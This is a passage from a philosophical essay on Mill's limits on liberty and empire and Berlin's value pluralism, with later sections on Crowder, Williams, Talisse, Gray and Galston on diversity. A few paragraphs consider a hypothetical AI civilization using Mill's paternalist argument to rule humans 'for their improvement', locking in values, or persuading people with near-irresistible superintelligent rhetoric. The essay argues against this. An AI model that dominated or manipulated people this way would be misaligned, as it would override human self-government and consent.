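Mill's exclusion leaves many communities with no claim to stay as they are. In an essay on military intervention, also from 1859, he wrote that barbarians have no rights as a nation except a right to whatever treatment will make them fit to become one as soon as possible. The exclusion did not cover the Mormons because a bad marriage custom did not take away their ability to read, argue and change their minds. Mill's view of "barbarians" also assumes that societies can be ranked on a single scale of progress, which fits badly with his praise of Europe for taking many different paths.

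Mill's support for empire is hard to excuse as a product of his time, because an earlier generation had criticized empire. Pitts shows in *A Turn to Empire* that Adam Smith, Edmund Burke and Bentham all considered European empires unjust, and disastrous for the conquerors too. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville were supporting the conquest of peoples outside Europe. Pitts attributes the change to Europeans' growing confidence in their own civilization and to theories of progress that had become less tolerant of cultural difference. Uday Mehta argues in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999) that liberals like Mill saw Indian life as an early stage of something they already understood, so they did not need to ask what it meant to the people who lived it. If Mehta is right, Mill broke his own rule about experiments in living by deciding what India's way of life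 was worth without asking the people who lived it.

Tunick defends Mill in *Tolerant Imperialism*, arguing that he wanted Britain to secure legal rights, toleration and a commercial economy that could cope with natural threats, not to remake Indians by force. Mill's record gives this some support. In 1836 he drafted a despatch against the policy of spending public money on English education at the expense of Sanskrit and Arabic learning, though the minister responsible for India blocked it. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he objects to a ban on importing opium into China because it restricts the freedom of the Chinese buyers, even though he thought only foreigners could improve China any further. If the principle of liberty protected these buyers, he may have meant to exclude fewer people from it than his language suggests. But his former employer, the East India Company, had made a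 great deal of money from opium, which may also have influenced his objection.

Even if Tunick is right, British officials still decided which Indian customs to tolerate. They would also decide when Indians were ready to govern themselves, and they had an obvious interest in saying they were not ready yet. Mill later became more worried about how colonists used their power, and he led a campaign to prosecute the governor of Jamaica after troops killed hundreds of black Jamaicans in 1865. But he never gave up the idea that one people could be entitled to rule another to improve it.

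### A distinctive civilization that stunts its members

A peaceful civilization, far from any other, might have a unique language and arts but teach every child to obey and never to wonder why. Mill would give it little credit for being unusual, and would probably say of it what he said of China. He would still refuse to invade, provided that people could leave and none of them asked for help. Outsiders could send missionaries and offer a home to anyone who wanted one. If the young kept leaving until nobody remained, he would consider that an improvement.

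This case is harder than Utah because of the children. Waldron notes that Mill gave each generation control over "the entire circumstances of the generation to come", but also expected parents to give their children a rational education, and Mill's final position is unclear. The freedom to leave is worth very little to a child who never learns that there is anywhere else to go. Tyndal raises a similar doubt about anyone who grows up in a closed group. A civilization like this might therefore fail Mill's conditions even if it had no border guards.

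Mill's exclusion of "backward" societies makes the problem worse. If this civilization has stunted its people so badly that they can no longer follow an argument, Mill would have to class them with the barbarians, whom a more advanced society may rule in order to improve them. So the more a civilization damages its members' minds, the less protection it has. Perhaps that is right, but it gives anyone who wants to rule other people a reason to describe them as stunted.

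### Could an AI civilization use Mill's argument against human ones?

An AI civilization might describe humans in the same way, saying that it is further above us than Mill believed Britain was above India, that it only wants to improve us, and that it can prove its methods work.

Humans have a good answer in Mill's text. He forbids compelling people for their own good once they can be guided by "conviction or persuasion", however much wiser the would-be ruler is. He did not think the cleverest people in England had a right to rule the others. Humans can learn from discussion, so a superintelligence that was good at explaining things would have less excuse for using force than a poor teacher would. The despotism Mill defended also had to bring people to the point where they no longer needed it. A guardianship meant to last forever would fail this test, so his argument cannot justify value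 lock-in.

The AI civilization might reply that Mill spoke of free and *equal* discussion, and that no discussion between a human and a superintelligence could be equal. A four-year-old learns a lot from talking to her parents, but they still don't let her cross a busy road alone. But adult humans can already run their lives by discussing things with one another, whether or not something cleverer is listening. Still, Mill never says how equal the discussion has to be, and India shows what can happen when rulers decide whether their subjects are ready. Someone who wants to use Mill to defend human independence would do better to drop his exclusion of "backward" societies.

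The kind of assimilation Mill supports in Brittany may be a greater danger to human civilizations, because it does not require force. An AI civilization could invite people to join it as equals and offer them its ideas, its protection and a share in its prestige. Most people might accept, and the rest could stay apart. If everyone who joined gave what Mill calls "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", he would have no objection in principle. He might regret losing a source of new ideas, or a way of life that somebody might have wanted to try, but not the end of a separate human civilization as such.

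Mill would need to say more about persuasion, though. The missionaries he was willing to send to Utah had only ordinary eloquence, and Mormons could turn them away. A superintelligent missionary might tell no lies and still be almost impossible to resist. Mill wanted people to oppose bad doctrines by "fair means", but the only unfair means he mentions is silencing those who teach them, which an AI civilization might never need to do.

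## Pagan Rome and Christian Europe: Berlin's case for incompatible values

Mill was untroubled by Brittany's absorption into France partly because he expected a merged people to keep the strengths of all its ancestors. Berlin thought this was not always possible, because some strengths exclude one another however skilfully people try to combine them. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin (1988) recalled that Machiavelli was the first to shake his faith that all true values must be compatible.

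### Two moralities

Niccolò Machiavelli (1469–1527) was an official of the Florentine republic until the Medici family retook the city in 1512. He then wrote *The Prince* and the *Discourses*, on how to win and keep power and build a strong state. Berlin was puzzled that such a clear writer had attracted more than twenty rival interpretations, as a satirist, a patriot, a neutral scientist and a teacher of evil, among others. The most influential modern interpretation came from the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce, who thought Machiavelli had separated politics from morals. In Croce's view, Machiavelli accepted that political crimes are still crimes and was anguished that rulers cannot do without them.

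Berlin found no anguish in Machiavelli's books. He thought Machiavelli was choosing one morality over another, and he argued this in *The Originality of Machiavelli*, which he first drafted for a meeting of political scientists in 1953 and published in a shorter version in The New York Review of Books in 1971. The pagan morality of Athens and the Roman Republic prizes courage, discipline, strength and public spirit. Christian morality prizes humility, mercy, the forgiveness of enemies and the salvation of the soul. Each is a view of what is worth wanting for its own sake. Machiavelli, who told a friend that he loved his country more than his soul, thought a free, strong and splendid republic was the best thing people could achieve, and he accepted what had to be sacrificed for it.

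Machiavelli's remarks on Philip of Macedon fit this reading. He advises a ruler who has conquered a province to change everything in it, so that everyone there owes their rank and wealth to him. Philip had done this, moving whole populations around as shepherds move their flocks. Machiavelli admits that these methods are cruel and unchristian, and says it would be better to live as a private citizen than to be a king by such means. But he thinks a ruler who wants to keep his power has to use them. Most men try a middle course, he says, "and so lose both worlds". He doesn't argue against people who choose the private life, and he accepts that they may be right about how to save their souls, but he wants them to stay out of government.

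He had several reasons for thinking no state could fully practise both moralities. Citizens who have learned to be meek will put up with bullies, and so will lose their freedom. Rulers who shrink from cruelty may bring down the state, as Machiavelli thought his old employer Piero Soderini had done in Florence. People who put their hopes in the next world will not devote themselves fully to building a city in this one. And anyone who thinks suffering and martyrdom can be supremely valuable may not even want the victories Romans prized.

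The points about meek citizens and squeamish rulers concern cause and effect, since a meek republic might do well if it had no enemies. With martyrdom, the values themselves conflict, because nobody can despise worldly glory and also pursue it wholeheartedly. Berlin knew that he was moving between these two kinds of conflict, and wrote that the frontier between what is impossible in principle and what is impossible in fact "seems dim". New technology can change what is possible in fact, so anyone who applies his argument to the future has to distinguish the two more sharply than he did.

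Berlin called Machiavelli a monist, not a pluralist, who sided with pagan morality and hardly noticed what he was giving up. This reading is open to dispute. Machiavelli says in the *Discourses* that Christianity, properly understood, allows people to defend and honour their country, which Berlin dismissed as smooth words. Sayer (2013) rejects Berlin's interpretation and argues that Machiavelli did esteem the moral virtues. If Sayer is right, Berlin was wrong to treat Machiavelli as a spokesman for pagan morality, but pagan and Christian morality would still conflict.

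A more serious gap in the argument is that a clash between two moralities does not show that both contain something good. Augustine thought the Romans' love of praise was a vice, though a useful one because it restrained worse vices. A thorough pagan could just as easily call humility a vice. Neither faces a dilemma, because the dilemma exists only for people who are drawn to both moralities. Berlin thought many Europeans were, because they believed in Christian goodness and had also inherited the ideals of Rome. They could find something to admire both in Brutus, who had his own sons executed for plotting against the Republic, and in Saint Francis, who gave away everything he owned.

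This is evidence that both moralities contain real goods, but it is far from proof. It also depends on what human beings can see as worth pursuing, a limit Berlin called the human horizon.

### Homer's chieftains and Herder's cultures

Two later thinkers helped Berlin extend the point from two moralities to whole cultures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood had introduced him to both. Giambattista Vico (1668–1744), a Neapolitan, argued that the Homeric poems could only have come from a harsh society ruled by greedy and cruel chieftains. The Athenians of the fifth century BC had better laws and philosophy but could not have composed the *Iliad*. If Vico was right, no society could have produced the finest work of both ages.

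The example is less decisive than Berlin needed. The Athenians did not have to live under chieftains to enjoy the *Iliad*, and neither do we, so some of the goods of a vanished society can outlive it, though its way of life cannot.

Johann Gottfried Herder (1744–1803), a German philosopher, thought every culture has its own centre of gravity, an idea of happiness that makes sense of its customs. On this view, a Norse saga should be judged by the standards of its own culture, not by those of French tragedy. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Herder considered cultures "comparable but incommensurable", so nobody could rank them on a single scale of progress.

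### Many, incompatible, incommensurable

Berlin often made three claims together: that values are many, that some are incompatible, and that some are incommensurable. A person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

Goods can be incompatible even if there is only one value. Someone who believes that pleasure is the only value still cannot spend the same evening at the opera and at a party across town. Different values can also be compatible. Friendship and knowledge are probably different values, but many people have plenty of both. And goods can be incompatible without being incommensurable. A Christian might hold that a single soul is worth more than any amount of glory. He would agree with Machiavelli that the two conflict, but he would always know which to choose.

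The last case shows that "incommensurable" has more than one meaning. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says philosophers have used it for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, say people call values such as liberty and equality incommensurable if they have no common measure, and call two options incomparable if neither seems at least as good as the other. The entry also describes the philosopher James Griffin's use of the word, which would cover the Christian's view. Griffin speaks of "trumping" when even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. But trumping still ranks the two values, and Berlin needs cases in which no ranking exists.

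Philosophers usually use a small-improvement test to argue that such cases exist. Suppose a student has to choose between training as a lawyer and training as a philosopher, the example that Andersson and Hsieh use. She has thought about it for months, and neither career seems better. Now a law firm offers to pay her £500 a year more than she expected. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would settle the matter, but she is no closer to a decision.

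The reasoning goes like this, with L for the law, L+ for the law with the extra £500, and P for philosophy:

1. L+ is better than L.
2. If L and P were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than P.
3. L+ is not better than P.
4. So L and P are not equally good.

Neither L nor P was better to begin with, so none of the three usual relations holds between them. The same test applies to societies. A Roman republic with one more aqueduct is better than the same republic without it, but someone who could not rank Rome against a commonwealth of Franciscans would hardly be able to do so just because Rome gained an aqueduct.

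Incommensurable goods can often still be compared. An extra £500,000 a year might well settle the student's choice, and a magnificent republic is presumably better than a squalid monastery where the monks quarrel. The test supports only the claim that sometimes neither option is better and the two are not equal.

Even that is open to challenge, because philosophy may be far better for the student without her knowing it. The test reveals something about value only if she would still be unable to rank the careers when she knew everything relevant about them, and nobody has ever known that much. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, raises a different doubt, that "better than" may be vague in the way that "bald" is. There may be no definite answer about which career is better, just as there may be none about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang has argued elsewhere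 for another possibility, that the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

These proposals matter to philosophers of value, but they make less difference to someone choosing a value system for a civilization. If the comparison is vague, or the options are on a par, even a perfectly informed adviser would have no definite verdict to give, just as if the options were incomparable. The adviser could give one only if the student's difficulty comes from ignorance.

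The test also does not show that there is more than one value. A person who cared only about pleasure might be unable to rank a hot bath against a good joke, even if the bath were made slightly warmer. So Berlin needs a separate argument for each of his claims.

### Against a final harmony

Berlin's best-known argument for incompatibility comes in the last section of "Two Concepts of Liberty". He attacks the old belief that somewhere, in scripture or science or the heart of a good man, there is a final solution in which all true values fit together. He quotes the Marquis de Condorcet, who believed that nature binds truth, happiness and virtue in an unbreakable chain. (Condorcet wrote this while hiding from his fellow revolutionaries, who wanted to arrest him.)

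Berlin starts from ordinary experience, in which liberty conflicts with equality, justice with generosity, and loyalty to friends with loyalty to the state. Nothing in experience supports the claim that these conflicts would disappear in a perfect world, so anyone who makes it needs some guarantee from outside experience, such as a proof that the universe is completely rational. Berlin knew of no such proof, and thought that without one people should accept that these values really do conflict.

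This only shifts the burden of proof, so that nobody is entitled to assume a final harmony. Berlin makes the much stronger claim that the belief in one is "demonstrably false". Berlin (1980) made it again in *Virtue and Practicality*, calling "one cannot have everything" an a priori proposition, and in 1988 he said it is a conceptual truth that some great goods "cannot live together". A general appeal to experience can't establish a conceptual truth, so he needs cases in which one good excludes another by its nature.

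Mercy and justice are a plausible example of incompatible values. A judge who shows mercy to a thief punishes him less than strict justice demands, so no judge can show the same thief both mercy and strict justice for the same theft. Learning more about thieves would not remove this conflict.

Berlin also argued on practical grounds that if a final harmony were possible, almost any sacrifice would be worth making to reach it. He blamed belief in such a harmony, more than any other belief, for the slaughter of individuals in the name of great ideals. That seems overstated, since many conquerors have killed for land or plunder with no theory of value, and Mill was a monist who persecuted nobody. The argument also would not show that monism is false, but it is a good reason to be wary of anyone who offers to permanently settle a society's values.

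### What complete knowledge would leave

Near the end of the lecture, Berlin mentions Mill's experiments in living with approval. In the same sentence he says that clear and certain answers are impossible "not merely in practice but in principle", even in a world of wholly good and rational people with wholly clear ideas. He seems to have thought that he and Mill were making the same point, but Mill's argument from discovery would no longer apply if the people in that world also knew everything. Berlin's argument would still apply because it doesn't depend on anyone being wrong.

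A superintelligence might be able to predict everything about a republic modeled on Rome, including what its soldiers and their widows would feel. It could then tell the citizens exactly how much mercy their republic would have to do without, but knowing this would not reduce the loss.

Berlin came close to discussing this case in a 1958 lecture. He opened by saying that where people agree about ends, only questions about means remain, and that "experts or machines" can settle those. Near the end he objected to the idea that all values have a place on one scale, because a slide rule could then make moral decisions. A superintelligence might calculate extraordinarily well, but if Berlin was right, it could not rank all values on a single scale because no such scale exists.

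It could still be very useful. It might find that the republic could be just as strong with half the cruelty, and anyone who cared about both strength and mercy would prefer that version without weighing one against the other. Berlin agreed that people can reason about means, and many apparently tragic choices might turn out to be avoidable in this way.

Berlin's argument is less secure than Mill's in one respect. Mill's applies now whether or not pluralism is true, but Berlin's would still hold if we had complete knowledge only if pluralism is true. Pluralism is a belief about value, so it might be mistaken. If a single correct ranking of values exists, complete knowledge would include it, and a superintelligence might find it.

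### The monist's replies

Monists can accept that values seem to conflict but deny that they ultimately do. They can blame the apparent conflict on scarcity or ignorance, or say that one value underlies all the others and determines which should prevail.

The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh had suggested that the conflicts between liberty and equality and between spontaneity and efficiency depend on how a society is organised. Berlin replied in a 1982 letter, collected in *More Explaining*, that he had never thought every conflict was permanent. A lack of resources might stop him from becoming both a first-class doctor and a splendid athlete, but perhaps that could change. Spontaneity and careful planning, however, seemed to him to exclude each other by their very meaning. He wavered on liberty and equality, first conceding that Parekh might be right and then denying that any reform or revolution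 could remove the conflict. His hesitation is understandable, because "equality" can mean anything from equal votes to equal incomes, and some kinds of equality restrict liberty far more than others.

Ignorance also explains some conflicts. Two parents may disagree about whether to be strict or gentle only because they lack evidence about what makes children happy. But the judge could know everything about the thief and still be unable to be both merciful and strictly just.

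The most ambitious reply is that one value underlies the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* says this view is attractive for its simplicity, because once monists have identified the "supervalue", much of the hard work is done. A utilitarian could compare Rome with a Christian commonwealth by asking which made people happier. Pluralists have to explain how anyone can compare values that have nothing in common. Berlin's answer is that people choose as they do because certain moral categories are part of their thinking and their sense of who they are. That may describe well how people choose, but it does not explain what would make one choice wiser than another, and monists are right to ask for that explanation.

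Berlin was suspicious of this kind of simplicity outside ethics too. In his work on language and knowledge, he attacked what he called the "Ionian Fallacy", the assumption that everything is made of one kind of stuff, as some early Greek philosophers thought everything was water. In "Two Concepts of Liberty", he insists that liberty is liberty, and not equality or happiness or a quiet conscience. A rich man who gives up some of his freedom so that poor people can eat may be doing the right thing. But he has less freedom than before, and saying that he now has a higher kind of freedom would only cause confusion.

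*Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* describes a related argument about regret and credits it to Bernard Williams and Michael Stocker. If happiness were the only value, a person who chose the happier of two options would have more of the only thing that matters, and would apparently have nothing to regret. Yet people often regret what they gave up even when they are sure they chose rightly, and this seems reasonable. The argument is not conclusive, because a choice can involve real loss even when only one kind of value is at stake. A lifeguard who can save only one of two drowning swimmers has good reason to grieve for the other.

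I would put more weight on a problem with the word "happiness" itself.

If happiness means a pleasant feeling, it leaves out most of what people admire in Brutus and Saint Francis, neither of whom was seeking it. A determined hedonist can accept this and say that glory and humility are worthless unless somebody enjoys them. If happiness instead includes such things as ingredients, as Mill sometimes suggests, then they can conflict, and happiness no longer provides a single scale for comparing them.

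In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the unity of value in another way, arguing that values support one another once people interpret them correctly. In his view, a law against murder takes away no liberty worth having, because the liberty that matters never included a freedom to kill. This is a good answer to one of Berlin's favourite examples, that total liberty for wolves "is death to the lambs", because the wolves seem to lose nothing of value. It works less well for the judge, because a thief who has completely reformed may deserve every day of his sentence, but it would still have been good to let him go home early.

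### What abundance would change

Advanced AI might make people much richer and let them live much longer, which would remove many of the conflicts that come from scarcity. One of these is Berlin's example of having to choose between being a doctor and being an athlete. With excellent teachers, no need to earn a living and several centuries of good health, a person could spend one century as an athlete and the next as a doctor.

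Berlin gives Antigone's story as an example of a conflict that nobody can eliminate. In Sophocles' play, her brother dies attacking Thebes, and Creon, the city's ruler, forbids anyone to bury him. Antigone owes her brother a burial and her city obedience, and no amount of wealth would have allowed her to do both. A wiser ruler might not have issued the decree, and good institutions can make such cases rarer, but a ruler who allowed the burial would have had to give up some of the distinction Creon wanted to draw between the city's defenders and its attackers.

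Longer lives would help with some conflicts that are not about resources. A person cannot carefully plan a spontaneous evening, but can plan on weekdays and be spontaneous at weekends. Other goods require a lifelong commitment. A woman who enters a convent intending to leave for a career in politics after eighty years has not given her life to God, even if she keeps all the rules until then.

The conflict between Rome and Christianity would change too. If loyal machines guarded the frontiers and kept bullies out of office, meek citizens might stay free, and a Christian commonwealth would be more practical than Machiavelli thought. But the same machines would leave citizens with little occasion for Roman courage, because people can't show fortitude without adversity. In his letter to Parekh, Berlin mentions the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who tended to think that only conflict truly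 stirs people to action. Abundance might therefore end some conflicts between goods by making one of them impossible.

Berlin also wondered whether Kafka or Dostoevsky would have written as they did if psychoanalysis had made them peaceful and happy. A civilization that could cure all such unhappiness would have to decide whether to do it. Most people would choose to cure Kafka, probably rightly, but he might then not have written *The Trial*.

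### What every civilization gives up

Berlin admitted that Machiavelli exaggerated, and that history consists mostly of mixtures and compromises. In 390, after the Christian emperor Theodosius had let his troops massacre thousands of people in Thessalonica, Bishop Ambrose of Milan refused him communion until he did public penance. Theodosius did the penance and remained emperor until he died. Christian Europe lived with similar compromises for centuries, though Machiavelli might have said they failed by both pagan and Christian standards. Its warriors, for example, founded monasteries so that monks would pray for them.

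So a society can have a good deal of both moralities, but not both in full. A warrior who kneels to a bishop has given up some of his pride, and monks who live behind a warrior's walls depend on killing they could not do themselves. A mixture may be better than either pure type but still lack the wholeheartedness each had.

If Berlin is right, every civilization gives up something of real worth, including the best one anybody could design. This conclusion requires only part of his pluralism, the claim that some real goods cannot be fully realised together in one society. It would hold even if a single scale ranked all goods, just as the lifeguard's loss is real even though every life has equal value. If some goods are also incommensurable, there may be no best civilization, because sometimes nobody can say that one society's losses are smaller than another's.

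The founders of a civilization therefore could not honestly promise that its value system left out nothing worth having, even if they had unlimited wealth and knew everything. If they locked that system in, the loss would be permanent. This is not by itself a criticism of the founders, since any other value system would also have left out something worth having. Pluralists disagree about whether the loss gives anyone a reason to want a second civilization.

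## Crowder against Berlin and Williams: do plural values call for more diversity?

In a 1994 article in *Political Studies*, the political theorist George Crowder argued that accepting value pluralism gives nobody a reason to be a liberal. He rejected the argument that pluralism supports liberalism by giving us a reason to value diversity. Berlin and the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote a joint reply. The dispute was mainly about liberalism, but anyone who wants to defend a variety of civilizations on Berlin's grounds needs the link between plural values and diversity that Crowder denied.

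### The exchange of 1994

In *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), Berlin and Williams describe the arguments Crowder attacked as having two steps. The first is that pluralism supports some value, and the second is that this value supports liberalism. Crowder considered six candidates for this value: tolerance, freedom of choice, humanity, diversity, personal autonomy, and truth or truthfulness. He thought the argument from truth failed at the second step and the other five failed at the first. He therefore held that pluralism does not support diversity.

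Berlin and Williams agreed with Crowder about tolerance, or at least about the argument he had examined. They defended the other candidates together, without a separate case for diversity, by answering three complaints he repeated. One was that people who are not pluralists can favour the same values. They thought this irrelevant, since a good cause "can have more than one friend". Another was that a pluralist can always ask, "why not the illiberal option?" They replied that anybody can ask that, and that Crowder had not shown why pluralists should find it especially hard to answer.

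The remaining complaint matters most for diversity. Crowder pointed out that on the pluralist's own account, each of these values is only one among others. Suppose a government plans to replace all its country's schools with a single type, and a pluralist objects that variety is good. The minister can answer that national unity is good too, and that pluralists have no ranking that puts variety first. Berlin and Williams saw no difficulty here, because the pluralist only has to make a better case for variety than the minister makes for unity. They wrote that pluralists can consistently stress a value "such as variety or autonomy" that other people rate lower or don't count as a value at all. But they warned that pluralists who claim that such a value is of *overriding* importance "may begin to be in trouble with pluralism", and they thought Mill was the liberal who sometimes came closest to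 doing that.

This dispute rested on a disagreement about what reasoning can do. Crowder had written that when incommensurable values conflict, he has no more reasons to draw on and must "simply rely on my own preferences and desires", a remark that Berlin and Williams called rather wild. They suspected him of confusing two claims. They accepted the first, that reason does not require one value to beat another in every case, but denied the second, that there is never anything reasonable to say about a particular case. Suppose an accountant discovers that an old friend has been stealing from the firm's pension fund. She should probably report it, but if the friend has merely taken a few long lunches, she probably shouldn't. Sensible people could discuss the two cases and agree on both answers, even though no rule that justice always outweighs loyalty, or the reverse, would produce both.

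The reply shows that a pluralist can consistently care about diversity, but not that a pluralist has to, or that variety should win in any particular dispute. Someone could accept all of it and still side with the minister about the schools. Berlin and Williams might not have minded this, because they disliked arguing at what they called an "immensely abstract level" and expected to learn more about liberalism from history.

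### "More, to this extent, must mean better"

Williams had sketched a more ambitious argument sixteen years earlier, in his introduction to Berlin's collection *Concepts and Categories* (1978). He argued that if there are many real, competing values, then the closer a society comes to living by only one, the more of them it overlooks or stifles. He concluded that "more, to this extent, must mean better."

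Williams immediately added that people cannot combine all values, and that some "become very pale in too much pluralistic company". A city might offer its workers a quiet room for twenty minutes of contemplation at lunchtime, but a Carthusian monk would hardly recognise it as contemplation. Williams saw this as a limit on how many values a single society can seriously respect. Where there are several societies, it is also a reason to keep some of them apart, because a value that weakens among many others may stay strong where it has fewer competitors. Williams came close to this idea when he said that we can grasp the point of a value by understanding a society that gave it less competition than ours does. But he seems to have had past societies in mind, and historians can study those without anyone having to keep them going.

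Williams had a second reason for favouring a liberal society. He thought that knowing that values are many and conflict is good in itself, because it is knowledge of a fundamental truth, and that liberal societies express this knowledge better than others. The two reasons support each other within one liberal country, but they can conflict between countries. A society wholly devoted to contemplation might preserve that value at full strength while its members believed that everyone else was wasting their lives. A world of such societies, each devoted to a different value, could realise a great many values without anyone in it knowing that they were all valuable.

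### Crowder's diversity argument

Crowder answered the reply briefly in 1996 and was already starting to change his mind. By the time he published *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* in 2002, he had become the best-known defender of the link he had once denied, and diversity was at the centre of his case. Boutland (2017), in a thesis for the University of Calgary, reports that Crowder quotes Williams's remark about more being better in nearly every defence of his argument. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

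1. There are many genuine goods, each valuable for its own sake as a part of human well-being.
2. None of these goods is inherently superior to the others.
3. So each of them gives people a reason to pursue it, and until a particular situation forces a choice, they all have an equal claim.
4. So people have a reason to promote as many of these goods as the situation allows.
5. So, other things being equal, a society that makes room for more of them is better.
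6. Liberal societies make room for more of them than other societies do.
7. So pluralists should favour liberal societies.

The crucial step is from line 3, that each good is real and worth pursuing, to line 4, that people should realise more of them. To apply the argument to civilizations, we can replace the last two lines with the claim that several civilizations can realise more goods than any single one. This gives the argument from coverage, which depends on the same step.

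Crowder limits his "principle of maximum diversity" with a requirement of coherence, because a society in which no norms took priority over any others would break down. He supports line 4 by comparing goods to the human capabilities listed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which include bodily health, play and taking part in politics. Crowder thinks a society is better if people can develop more of these capabilities, and better still if they can interpret them in different ways.

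The comparison is less helpful than it looks. Nussbaum's list is persuasive because each person seems to need everything on it. Someone with friends but no health, for example, is missing something. It is much less clear that a contented nun is missing anything because her country has no mountaineers.

Applying the argument to civilizations instead of societies also changes which societies it supports. Crowder uses it to rule out theocracy, fascism and state communism because each imposes a narrow set of values on its citizens. But a small theocracy in an otherwise liberal world might realise a kind of shared devotion found nowhere else. It would then add to the diversity of values in the world, even though it reduced diversity within its own borders. People who want to maximise diversity therefore have to say whether they mean diversity within each society or across the world.

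### Two museums and a contradiction

The American philosopher Robert Talisse has raised several objections to the diversity argument, and Boutland thinks one of them is based on a misreading. Talisse objects that nobody can value all goods equally if many of them exclude one another. But Crowder says only that the goods have an equal claim on us until we have to choose. A person can, for example, admire both monks and explorers without trying to be both.

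Talisse also accuses Crowder of an error of scope, like the one he finds at the start of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says that every pursuit aims at some good, and concludes that there is a good at which all things aim. By the same reasoning, since everyone has a mother, someone is everyone's mother. Talisse thinks Crowder similarly moves from the claim that many different values contribute to human flourishing to the claim that people need many different values around them to flourish. In reply to an earlier version of the objection, Crowder said he was not deriving a value from a fact, because his premises are already about what is valuable. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge about scope, because there may be many good ways to live and a person needs only one of them.

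Talisse then asks what "better" means in Williams's remark. It might mean that a society with more values gives its citizens more options and so more liberty. But that makes liberty the standard for judging societies, and pluralists deny that any single value is the standard. Using justice or equality instead would raise the same problem. Perhaps Williams meant only that such a society has more good things in it. To test this, Talisse imagines one museum that has only the most important Impressionist paintings and a much larger one that covers the whole history of art. Talisse thinks people can call the larger museum better only if they have already decided what museums are for, such as teaching visitors about history, and that purpose would then be the single standard for museums.

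Talisse's claim seems too strong for one version of the case. Suppose a larger museum has every painting a smaller one has, hung just as well, plus a wing of Chinese landscapes. Visitors who care about landscapes gain, at no loss to those who care about Impressionism. We can see that this is an improvement without deciding what museums are for, though someone might miss the smaller museum's concentration on one subject, as Williams's point about pale values would lead us to expect. But if the larger museum had to sell half its Monets to pay for the landscapes, Talisse would be right that its defenders need some way of comparing what it gained with what it lost. Choices between civilizations are usually more like this second case, because land, resources and people are limited.

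In a 2009 essay that Boutland discusses at length, Matthew Moore argues that every attempt to draw political conclusions from pluralism, whether by Berlin, Crowder or anyone else, contradicts itself. He reasons that if values cannot be ranked, nobody can recommend one set over another. In his view, anyone who recommends a society for its diversity therefore treats diversity as supremely important, which pluralism rules out.

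Berlin and Williams had in effect answered this fifteen years earlier with the point that a value can decide a particular case without being supreme in all of them. Boutland answers instead that the dispute needs more pluralism. The values Berlin usually discussed, such as courage and honesty, belong to individual lives, but others belong to groups and to politics. If diversity is a political value, people who favour it are not ranking courage above honesty. That may remove the contradiction, but other political values, such as peace and unity, would still compete with diversity. Neither answer supplies the missing step from line 3 to line 4, and together they show only that a pluralist can consistently accept line 4 on other grounds.

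### Gray's peace between ways of life

John Gray, an English philosopher who admired Berlin and wrote a book about him, thinks pluralism undermines liberalism. In *Onde os pluralistas e os liberais se separam*, the Portuguese version of his essay "Where Pluralists and Liberals Part Company", Gray (1998) argues that if no value has a unique priority, then liberty has none either. He adds that principles of justice cannot settle conflicts between values, because they contain views about what is good for people, and those views conflict in the same way. He concludes that liberalism is not the ideal for all humanity, and that some liberal and some non-liberal governments are legitimate. He judges a government by how well it protects people's ways of life and keeps a workable peace between them, provided it meets a universal minimum that rules out such things as slavery and genocide.

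The same reasoning would apply to diversity. If no value has a unique priority, it would not in itself be a mistake for a country, or a world, to choose uniformity for the sake of solidarity. Gray's pluralism therefore supports letting different civilizations live in peace much more clearly than it supports having more of them. He says that liberal and non-liberal governments need not be rivals, since they can be alternatives.

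Crowder (1998), in *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*, grants that Gray's attack has force against some traditional defences of liberalism but thinks he exaggerates its reach, particularly when he treats liberalism as merely one form of life among others. This objection is partly right, since monks, gamblers and revolutionaries can live on the same street in a liberal city. But some ways of life need a society that liberals would reject. Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism*, gives the example of courtly virtue, the chivalry of a medieval aristocrat, which may have been a real form of human excellence but depended on a very unequal society. A liberal democracy can allow jousting as a hobby, but it can't allow the lords' rank and power. Even the most tolerant world state would therefore exclude some goods, though the peasants who supported those lords might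 have thought that courtly virtue didn't justify the inequality.

Gray also makes a claim that is awkward for anyone who wants to preserve many civilizations. He thinks Christianity and Islam are rivals because each claims to have found the right way of life for everybody, and that if pluralism is true, both claims are mistaken. People who accepted pluralism would lose this reason to fight, but they might also lose their reason for living as they do, since many people keep a demanding way of life because they believe it is the only true one. A pluralist who values such ways of life may therefore have to hope that the people who follow them never accept pluralism. Baltzly notes that a great many citizens believe their way of life is the only true one, which limits the appeal of a politics founded on pluralism.

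### Values or cultures?

William Galston, an American political theorist who advised President Clinton, tried to accommodate such people. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he takes up Gray's challenge that a pluralist cannot let freedom from interference override every other good, and must accept that people can flourish in lives of habit, tradition or obedience to authority. Leslie Green, in a review of the book, says Galston uses "liberalism" to mean a political theory that values social diversity and tolerance. According to a review in The Christian Century, Galston argues that a liberal democracy has to allow undemocratic and illiberal communities within it. The members of these communities must be free to leave.

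Galston's main reason is what he calls expressive liberty, the freedom to live by one's own idea of what is good or true. He thinks people who lack it are forced to "live a lie". Boutland objects that Galston gives this liberty priority over other values, which pluralists are not supposed to do. Richard Arneson, in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, says that Galston is wrong. Incommensurability is a weak basis for toleration. Suppose nobody can rank life in a fishing village against life in a factory town. Then nobody can say that a government that moves the villagers into the town has given them a worse life. It may well have wronged them, but only because they had a claim to decide for themselves or because the move made them miserable, and a monist could object on the same grounds.

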